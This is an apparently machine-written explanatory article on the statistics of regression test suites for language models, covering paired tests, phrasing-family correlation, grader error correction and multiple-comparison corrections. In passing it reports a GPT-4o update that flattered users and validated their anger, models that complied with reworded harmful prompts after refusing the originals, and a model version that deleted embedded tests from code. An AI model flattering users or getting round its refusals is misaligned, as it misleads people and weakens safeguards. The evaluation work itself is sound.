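# Keeping a growing suite of behavioural tests for language models statistically valid

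## What a behavioural test suite measures and how its results can mislead

A behavioural test suite is a collection of prompts that developers run on every new version of a language model to check how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or tells a user that a bad plan is bad. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release the new version. Most suites grow over time. When a model misbehaves in a way that nobody had tested for, someone adds a prompt that reproduces the failure, and later versions have to pass it too.

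Behavioural testing comes from software engineering, where it has a good record. The results are harder to interpret for language models because answers vary from one run to the next, one kind of misbehaviour can appear under endlessly many wordings, and developers keep changing the model in response to the same results they later use to judge it.

### Items, graders and releases

A suite is made up of items, each of which is one test prompt with a rule for what counts as a pass. For example, a user might paste in a business plan with an obvious flaw and ask for an opinion, and the model passes if its answer mentions the flaw. The grader applies the rule, and can be a person, a short program that looks for a word or a number, or a second language model working from written instructions. A behaviour is what a group of items should measure, in this case not flattering the user. A phrasing family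 is a group of items that present the same situation in different words, such as the same business plan with a polite request, a blunt one or one full of typing errors. A release is a new version of the model on which the developers run the suite before deciding whether to ship it.

Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around it, the same model scored 95%.

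Results also vary by chance. The guide treats each attempt at an item as a separate trial and recommends running several, because a model that succeeds three times in four will pass all three of three trials only about 42% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper attributes this to a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but a single prompt can't distinguish such a change from ordinary variation between runs.

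### From software testing to CheckList

After each change to a program, programmers rerun the tests that earlier versions passed to check that nothing has stopped working, a practice called regression testing. The developers of SQLite, a database program, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added tests that would expose it. They have added thousands of tests this way over the years, and the full collection must pass before each release.

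This suits ordinary software because a program mostly gives the same output for the same input, and a programmer can read the faulty lines and work out which other inputs would reach them. Even so, a repair sometimes covers only the narrow case where somebody first noticed the bug. A language model has no faulty line to find. Developers fix it by training it further or rewriting its instructions, and either may change its answers to prompts unrelated to the original failure.

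In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language processing with a method called CheckList. The models they tested did narrow tasks, such as labelling a tweet as positive or negative. Testers who use CheckList work through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, and write up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test checks for the right answer on simple cases. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city's name for another, and the model fails if its label changes. A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. For example, adding an insult to a tweet about an airline should not make the model rate the tweet more positively.

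In these tests, three commercial systems each misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Two research models failed some simple negation tests even though they had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences with negation in a standard dataset.

One of the commercial systems belonged to Microsoft, whose team had already been through many rounds of finding bugs, fixing them and adding new examples to its benchmarks. In a session of about five hours with CheckList, the team wrote roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help, and discovered many bugs it had not known about. This account comes from the method's inventors and gives no count of the bugs. Still, the cycle of finding, fixing and adding was routine by 2020, and it had left gaps that a single session could expose. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned against reading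 too much into a pass, since a model that passes simple fairness tests is only "not unfair enough to fail" them.

The cycle is now standard advice for language models. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and moving tasks the model has mastered into a regression suite, where it should pass nearly everything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model or its prompt templates change. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, automates the comparison by computing the change in each test's pass rate and flagging changes that cross a threshold. Users must choose the threshold themselves.

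Whole behaviours can be added to a suite in the same way as single items. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the behaviour tests before launch generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the usual term for flattery and undue agreement, so better statistics would not have helped. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout and started adding sycophancy tests.

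### A running example

An invented suite serves as an example here. At its first release it covers 40 behaviours with 50 items each, for a total of 2,000 items. Each behaviour's 50 items present 10 situations, each phrased in 5 ways. At every later release the developers add 5 behaviours of the same size, so the tenth release covers 85 behaviours with 4,250 items. Each time, they compare the new version of the model with the previous one, behaviour by behaviour.

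Adding behaviours to a suite can distort the overall score. Suppose a model passes 95% of the items for the 40 old behaviours and 60% of the items for 5 new ones, which the developers added because the model was bad at them. The average over all 45 behaviours is about 91%, so a chart of the overall score would show a fall of four points even if the model had not changed.

### The score on the items and the population pass rate

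Suppose the model passes 40 of the 50 flattery items. The 80% pass rate exactly describes one run on those 50 prompts. But the developers usually want to know the population pass rate, which is how often the model would pass across all prompts of that kind, nearly all of which have never been written down.

The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction using different terms. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a publication of February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST computed confidence intervals for both. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true figure in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also account for chance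 in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions even when the same data are not enough to determine which is better in general.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the usual calculation for inferring a population pass rate from a suite's pass rate, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A suite that grew out of failures does not satisfy this assumption, because its items over-represent the problems that testers and users happened to notice. Such a suite is still a reasonable guard against the return of old failures. To estimate a population pass rate, developers would have to specify the population, such as last month's requests from users, and then pick situations from it without regard to how the model does on them.

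Adding only failed prompts to the suite can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model passes a prompt 80% of the time, but a tester sees it fail once and adds the prompt to the suite. At the next release, the model has an 80% chance of passing even if nobody has fixed anything. Running the old version on the prompt several more times would show that it usually passed.

The 50 items may provide less information than 50 unrelated items would, because they include five phrasings of each situation. If the five phrasings passed or failed independently, a standard formula would put the 95% interval around 40 passes out of 50 at roughly 67% to 89%. If they always passed or failed together, the result would be equivalent to 8 passes out of 10, and the interval would run from about 49% to 94%. Real suites fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that,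 on two popular benchmarks, accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty.

Running the same items more times does not fix this, though how much it helps depends on where the variation comes from. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, and their results varied more from question to question. On logical fallacies, results varied more between repeated runs of the same question than between questions. Repeating the table problems would therefore add little, and a better estimate would need new questions.

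A model can also respond quite differently to prompts that are close to a tested one but not in the suite. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of a fixed set of harmful prompts. But when both models were given 1,836 altered versions, an automatic classifier judged that a model had complied after refusing the original in 312 cases. The alterations were designed to find failures, so the 312 cases can't be used to estimate a population pass rate either.

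### False alarms and missed regressions

When comparing two versions, testers can report a change where there is none (a false alarm) or fail to report a real decline (a missed regression). The p-value, commonly used to limit false alarms, is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed.

Suppose that six of the 50 flattery items change their result between two releases, and all six are negative flips, meaning that the old version passed them and the new one fails them. If the versions were equally good and the items independent, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Developers using the common 5% threshold would report a regression. But if the six items belong to only two phrasing families, and the items in each family change together,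 there are only two independent changes, which would go the same way half the time by chance.

The same convention also leaves some real declines unreported. Five negative flips and no positive ones, a drop of ten points, give a p-value of about 6%, so the drop is not reported. A large p-value therefore does not show that the model has stayed the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a change.

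Some regressions are large enough to see without statistics. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests embedded in a piece of Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Smaller declines are harder to detect. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code, its programming assistant, less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the assistant's code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect the resulting 3% drop in quality. In the running example, a three-point fall on one behaviour is a change of only one or two items out of 50.

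### Four problems of a growing suite

The more tests a suite has, the more false alarms it produces. If each of the 40 behaviours has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a release that changes nothing will produce two on average, and by the tenth release the suite will have grown enough to produce more than four. Probability theory is enough to work out most of this, including what the standard corrections achieve, provided that the corrections' assumptions about how the tests depend on one another hold for the suite.

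A fix, meaning any change to the model or its instructions that removes an observed failure, may work only for the wording in the suite. Researchers cannot determine mathematically how well a given fix generalises to other wordings. They have to apply the fix and then test the model on rewordings they did not use to develop it.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next change to a model based on earlier results on the same test items. Over many rounds, it can raise the score on those items without improving the behaviour. Theorems bound this effect in the worst case, but experiments with development loops and simulations on recorded answers are needed to estimate its size when developers are honestly trying to improve a model.

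Contamination occurs when the suite's items, or text derived from them, end up in the model's training data. The main evidence comes from test sets that many people used for years, where researchers can compare scores on the old items with scores on fresh ones. A model that does better on the old items may have seen them in training, but adaptive reuse or harder fresh items could produce the same gap.

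## The statistics of comparing two model versions

The simplest comparison between two releases is of a single behaviour. In the running example, the developers run the old and new versions of the model on the same 50 flattery items to see whether the new version flatters people more.

### Counting the items that changed

Suppose the old version passes 45 items and the new version passes 38. Item by item, the results might look like this:

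| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 36 | 9 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 3 |

Only the 11 items whose results changed between versions provide evidence about which version is better. Nine are negative flips (new failures) and two are new passes. The other 39 had the same result under both versions.

If the versions are equally good, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin, however hard the item is. When each version passes an item with probability p, the old version passes and the new one fails with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability. There are 55 ways to get exactly nine heads in 11 tosses, 11 ways to get ten and one way to get 11, so the probability of nine or more is (55 + 11 + 1)/2¹¹ = 67/2048, or about 3.3%. Statisticians call this calculation the sign test or, for pass/fail results, the exact McNemar test.

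This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results that point to a decline. That is reasonable if the developers decided beforehand to test only for declines. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the p-value to 6.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Flips come in whole numbers, so the exact test usually produces fewer false alarms than the threshold allows and, as a result, misses more real declines. A common adjustment, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it gives (55/2 + 11 + 1)/2048, or 1.9% one-sided and 3.9% two-sided. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version for comparisons on 15 to 100 items, based on extensive simulations, although this version doesn't strictly guarantee that the false alarm rate stays below the threshold.

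Evan Miller of Anthropic argued for pairing in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. When two models do badly on the same questions, comparing them question by question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. In the example above, the 14-point drop has a standard error of about 6.3 points with pairing and 7.4 points if the developers treat the two runs as unrelated.

Pairing doesn't always change the result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed at the 5% threshold with or without pairing. But those models came from several developers, and successive versions of one model probably have a stronger tendency to get the same items wrong.

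### Phrasings of the same situation

The coin-toss calculation requires the flips to be independent, which they usually aren't when the 50 items are ten situations in five phrasings each.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure how much grouping related items increases the variance of the average score. Here m is the number of items in each group, and the intraclass correlation ρ describes how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 when phrasings of one situation behave like unrelated items and 1 when they always pass or fail together. The term (m − 1)ρ appears because each item shares its group with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ times the variance of a single item. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so 50 items give as much information as about 15 independent ones (50/3.4), and the standard error is about 1.8 times as large (√3.4).

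The value of ρ varies greatly between kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.03.

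Phrasings of one situation probably resemble the mathematics templates more than the repositories, but Qiu didn't study behaviours like flattery. Developers would have to estimate ρ from their own results, preferably from earlier releases, because ten situations are too few for a good estimate. With ten templates, the usual remedy, resampling whole groups from the test data, produced intervals that covered the right answer 85% of the time. When Qiu widened ordinary intervals using a ρ from separate data, coverage on the tests with grouped problems rose to between 93% and 98%. To compare two versions, developers need the ρ of the changes in results, which may be lower than the ρ of the scores because pairing already removes the effect of a situation that is hard for both versions.

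A simpler approach is to treat each situation as one observation. Suppose four of the nine new failures come from one situation, three from another and two from a third, while both new passes come from a fourth. Results in the other six situations haven't changed. The changes are −4, −3, −2 and +2, which add up to −7. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 16 ways to assign the four signs, and three of them give a total of −7 or lower, so the one-sided p-value is 3/16, or about 19%. The same 11 flips gave 3.3% when the developers treated them as independent.

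With this test, a decline confined to four situations cannot reach the 5% threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 6%. If five situations all get worse, the p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. Developers who can run only 50 prompts will therefore usually learn more about a behaviour from 50 situations than from ten situations with five phrasings each. They still need several phrasings to find out whether a fix works only for particular wordings.

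### When every item passes

The usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of items. If the model passes every item, the formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail.

This is an extreme case of a wider problem with small tests. The formula is normally used with the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Position* that methods based on the theorem usually give error bars that are far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo found that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For paired pass/fail results, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100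 items. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference, both of which remain usable when the counts are small.

When there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate can also be calculated exactly. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 independent items, it is about 6%. When ρ is 0.6, the 50 flattery items are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the bound is about 18%. If all five phrasings of each situation always passed or failed together, the developers would have only ten independent observations, and the bound would be about 26%. The developers can't tell from a perfect score which of these figures applies, because estimating ρ requires some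 failures. The bound also assumes that the items are a random sample from the population, which a collection of past failures is not.

### Repeated runs and rare failures

Running one prompt 50 times without a failure gives the same 6% bound, but only for the model's failure rate on that prompt. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, the reasons answers vary between runs include random sampling of the answer, differences in hardware and randomness in the test environment.

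*Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows how much repeated runs help by splitting the variance of a pass rate into one part from the choice of items and another from variation between runs. Running each item K times divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. If the probability of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Developers should average the runs for each item before computing the standard error, because treating them as extra items would make the result look more certain than it is.

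Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, does not necessarily make the score less noisy. In a true/false example in the same paper, setting the temperature to zero made the model always give its more likely answer, so each item's pass probability became either 0 or 1 and the variance between items tripled. The score was as noisy as a single run at the original temperature, and repeating the run no longer reduced the noise.

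Rare failures require much larger samples than 50 items per behaviour. If a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts, developers need about 3,000 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from a rate of two in 1,000 takes about 23,500 prompts for each version, assuming a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

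### Detecting a decline and ruling one out

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that, under plausible assumptions about how two models' scores vary, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 independent questions. Under the same assumptions and with the same power, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with 50 independent questions and about 24 points with 15.

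To show that the new version is about as good as the old one, the developers need a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest decline they would accept, and then calculate the largest decline compatible with the data. If the calculated decline is smaller than the margin, they can rule out an unacceptable decline.

Suppose the margin is five points and the 50 items produce three new failures and three new passes, so the pass rate hasn't changed. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each of the two counts and two to the number of items, which gives a standard error of √8/52, or about 5.4 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the decline is 1.645 times that, or about nine points, so the developers can't exclude a five-point decline. Allowing for the phrasing families would raise the upper end to about 16 points.

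The whole suite gives a much more precise result. If the same share of the 2,000 items flipped, with equal numbers in each direction, the developers could exclude an average decline of more than about 2.4 points, even after allowing for phrasing. But improvements in other behaviours could offset a large decline on the flattery items in this average. To have an 80% chance of excluding a five-point decline in one behaviour when nothing has changed, the developers would need about 300 independent items, or about 1,000 items in phrasing families of five.

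Recent work on language model evaluation rarely uses non-inferiority tests, but it does use the closely related equivalence tests, which exclude a change beyond a margin in either direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used one to check whether two versions of a grader would agree more closely if both received the same background facts. The facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the test excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang could therefore conclude that the facts made little difference, which is a stronger claim than that they detected no effect.

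Some methods make large suites cheaper to run. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to choose the most informative questions, and matches the precision of random selection with as few as a fifth of the questions. The method estimates only the score on a fixed collection of questions, so it does not reduce uncertainty about the population pass rate.

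### Why newly added items seem to improve

The tests above assume that the developers chose the items without looking at the old version's results. Adding items because the old version failed them breaks this assumption.

Suppose testers try 200 new prompts, and the model fails each of them 20% of the time. It fails about 40 on the first run, and the testers add those to the suite. If the next release uses the same model, it will fail about eight of the 40, so the failure rate on these prompts appears to have dropped from 100% to 20%. A sign test is also misleading here, because 32 new passes and no new failures give a one-sided p-value of about one in four billion.

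Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The testers kept only the prompts that the model failed on the first run, where it had been unlucky, and its luck was average on the second run. The model now fails about 32 of the 160 prompts that it passed the first time, so over all 200 prompts about as many results change from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

If the developers compare the new version only with a fresh run of the old one on the 40 prompts, the apparent fix disappears, because the old version also fails about eight. Testers can also require a prompt to fail several times before they add it. Of the 200 prompts, only one or two would fail three runs in a row. This keeps out most accidental failures, but the developers still need a fresh run afterwards, because a prompt that fails half the time can fail three times in a row.

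### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

None of these calculations accounts for grading errors. Suppose a language model grades the flattery items and, compared with human judgments, flags 70% of the flattering answers and 10% of the good ones. If the true failure rate is f, the grader flags 0.7f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.6f of the answers. A fix that halves the true failure rate from 10% to 5% therefore lowers the measured rate by only three percentage points, from 16% to 13%.

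The developers reverse the calculation to estimate the true rate. If the grader flags 16% of the answers, the estimate is (0.16 − 0.1)/0.6 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation for language models.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies random error and the grader's error rates are themselves estimates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes both sources of error. They calculate that if a grader with the error rates above passes 30% of a model's answers, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, however many items the developers run.

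A perfect score can mean little when the grader misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that when such a grader reports a failure rate of zero, the true rate can't be bounded without independent human labels. Suppose human labels had shown that a grader flags 20% of failures and never flags a good answer. If it flagged none of 50 independent items, the upper bound would be about 6% on the rate of flagged answers, and so about 29% on the true failure rate.

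The grader may also make different mistakes on each of the two versions being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen because it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval far from zero.

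Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from about −64 to +53 points. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the pass rate on the human-labelled answers, then adjusts it using the grader's results on the rest. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval missed the true value. No correction worked well here, because the grader was so poor on one of the models.

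Successive versions of one model should differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but a fix can still change something that affects the grader's scores. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data in which a new instruction makes a model's feedback plainer and shorter, and raises its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader is biased towards long answers, and its scores show no difference between the versions. Correcting the scores with 15 human-labelled items per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

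In the same example, the grader's agreement with the human labels was high, at 0.83 where 1 is perfect. High overall agreement is therefore not enough to justify using raw grades in a comparison. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version, on the same randomly chosen items. The labels should also not be used to tune the grader.

### When the grader changes

Developers also replace their graders, often with a newer version of the same model. In the example above, the grader flagged 16% of the answers when the true failure rate was 10%. Suppose a new grader flags 90% of the flattering answers and only 5% of the good ones. On the same answers, it would flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. A chart of the scores would show a 2.5-point improvement when the developers switched graders, even if the tested model hadn't changed.

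Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three graders score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote specific comments on each one. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals chosen as test cases, but the difference on a broader collection was small enough to be due to chance. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading a grader within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

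A newer or larger grader isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found a robust gain at only one step up in size among Qwen3 graders, and none between successive releases of MiniMax's models. Averaging several runs of the same grader makes its scores more stable but not more accurate, as *LLM Judges as Raters* points out.

To keep the comparison fair, developers can save the old version's answers and have the new grader mark both sets. They should still check the grader's error rates on each version against human labels. Rescoring a small set of saved answers can also show when a grader has changed without notice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five shifts.

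Zhang and Yang propose a longer check of about 200 gradings, with a different response to each kind of change. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, developers should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently, they have to regrade the old answers. If it is only consistently stricter or more lenient, they can adjust the old scores. The check gave the diagnosis that fit two later pairs of graders, but Zhang and Yang had set its thresholds after seeing some of their data. All their graders gave numerical scores, and nobody has yet shown how well the check works for a suite of pass/fail items.

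## The statistics of many tests and many releases

In the running example, the developers make 40 comparisons at the first release, each with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. By the twelfth release the suite covers 95 behaviours, and the chance is over 99%. Over the 12 releases the developers make 810 comparisons, which would produce about 40 false alarms if no behaviour ever changed.

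Results on single items can change even when the model stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports running several sets of items twice on the same models. On one set of 18 flawed items that the models should have rejected, Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on seven between runs. Four changes went one way and three the other, so a McNemar test showed no significant difference. Across 40 or 95 sets, the changes in some will go mostly one way by chance. Developers can check how often this causes false alarms in their own suite by comparing the old version with itself, since any alarm must then be false. This check misses the false alarms that arise when two equally good versions happen to fail on different items.

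Tools that flag regressions by the size of the change have the same problem. In a pilot with text classifiers, *Alteron* flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about four of the 16 would be due to chance. But the false alarm rate of a fixed size threshold varies, because scores on small groups of items fluctuate more than scores on large ones.

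### Four corrections on one list

Suppose ten comparisons produce the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns give the thresholds that three standard corrections set for each p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
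| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without any correction, the developers would report the first six as declines.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold is then 0.005 for all ten, and the developers report only the first two. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so ten tests with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each have at most a 5% chance of producing any, whether or not the tests are independent.

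Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and always reports at least as many changes. The developers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here they report three changes. To see why the easier thresholds are safe, suppose that four of the ten behaviours really declined and six did not. Before the developers first report one of the six, they can have reported at most the four real declines, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/6. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of those six behaviours' p-values to be at or below 0.05/6, which has a probability of at most 5%.

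The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the changes reported. The developers sort the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k/10. They find the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then report it and every smaller one. Here that is the fifth, so they report five declines, including the fourth, whose p-value exceeds its own threshold.

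This guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they are positively dependent in the sense that, roughly, a low p-value on one test never makes low p-values on the others less likely. Both conditions can fail when developers grade the same answers for two behaviours, such as caution and helpfulness, because a chance refusal raises one score and lowers the other. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows for any dependence by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, which leaves only two declines in this list. For 95 tests the divisor is about 5.1.

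If nothing has changed, any reported decline is false, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, like Holm's, keeps the chance of reporting one at 5%. The two differ when there are many real changes. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran 166 tests of whether training had improved several small models. They argued that positive dependence was plausible because tests within a training run shared items and a starting model. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allowed them to report 77 improvements, with p-values up to 0.0228, whereas Bonferroni's threshold would have been 0.0003. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about four of the 77 would be false, and the procedure can't show which ones.

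### Which tests to count together

A correction depends on how many tests the developers count as one family, and they can make it milder by counting fewer. It is safest to define the family before seeing the results. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) applied Holm's procedure to all 28 pairs of systems instead of a shortlist, so that the number of tests did not depend on which systems did well. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reported two corrections, one over all 40 tests and one over the 28 specified in its written plan. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tested whether cues in the prompt changed how often models refused, corrected separately for harmful and harmless prompts, with 24 tests in each family.

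Correcting for multiple tests can change which of an evaluation's results are significant. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gave four models personas such as "female" or "migrant" and compared their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 McNemar tests on 100 questions each, five were significant before a Bonferroni correction and two after it. But the paper corrected only for the number of pairs within each type of persona, which was at most six. Treating all 720 tests as one family would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.00007.

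Five is also far fewer than the 36 false alarms expected from 720 tests if each had a 5% false-alarm rate. This is probably because few answers changed between personas, and McNemar tests rarely reach significance when only a handful of answers change. The 40 false alarms in the running example are an upper estimate for the same reason.

If the developers treat each release's tests as a family and use Bonferroni's correction, the threshold for the flattery items falls from 0.00125 at the first release to about 0.0005 at the twelfth, only because the suite has gained other behaviours. With 50 independent items, a decline can meet the first threshold only if at least ten items change result, and if exactly ten do, all must be new failures. If the developers instead treat each of the ten situations as one observation, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The threshold is below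 that value from the fourth release on, so they could not report a decline even if all ten situations got worse.

Developers can make declines in the most serious behaviours easier to detect by giving those tests larger shares of the 5%. For example, five grave behaviours could share half of it, with a threshold of 0.005 each, while the other 35 share the rest, with about 0.0007 each. In the graphical approach, developers also draw arrows between tests. When a test finds a decline, its share of the 5% passes along the arrows to tests that have not yet found one. Holm's procedure is the special case with equal shares and arrows between every pair of tests. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) extends the graphical approach to e-values, a newer measure of evidence.

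### Tests that rise and fall together

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. In 2,000 simulated evaluations the actual rate was 19%, because pairs that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4.2%, and a single overall test for any difference among the four models had a rate of 5.2%.

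In the same paper's comparison of six real models, five pairs differed significantly, and three still did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. One of the three was borderline, because a different and equally defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary for correlated tests, and a max-T permutation test measures by how much. To use one at a release, the developers would:

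1. Toss a coin for each situation and, if it lands heads, swap the old and new versions' results on all the items that belong to it.
2. Recalculate the decline on every behaviour, in units of its standard error, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded declines exceed as the threshold for every behaviour.

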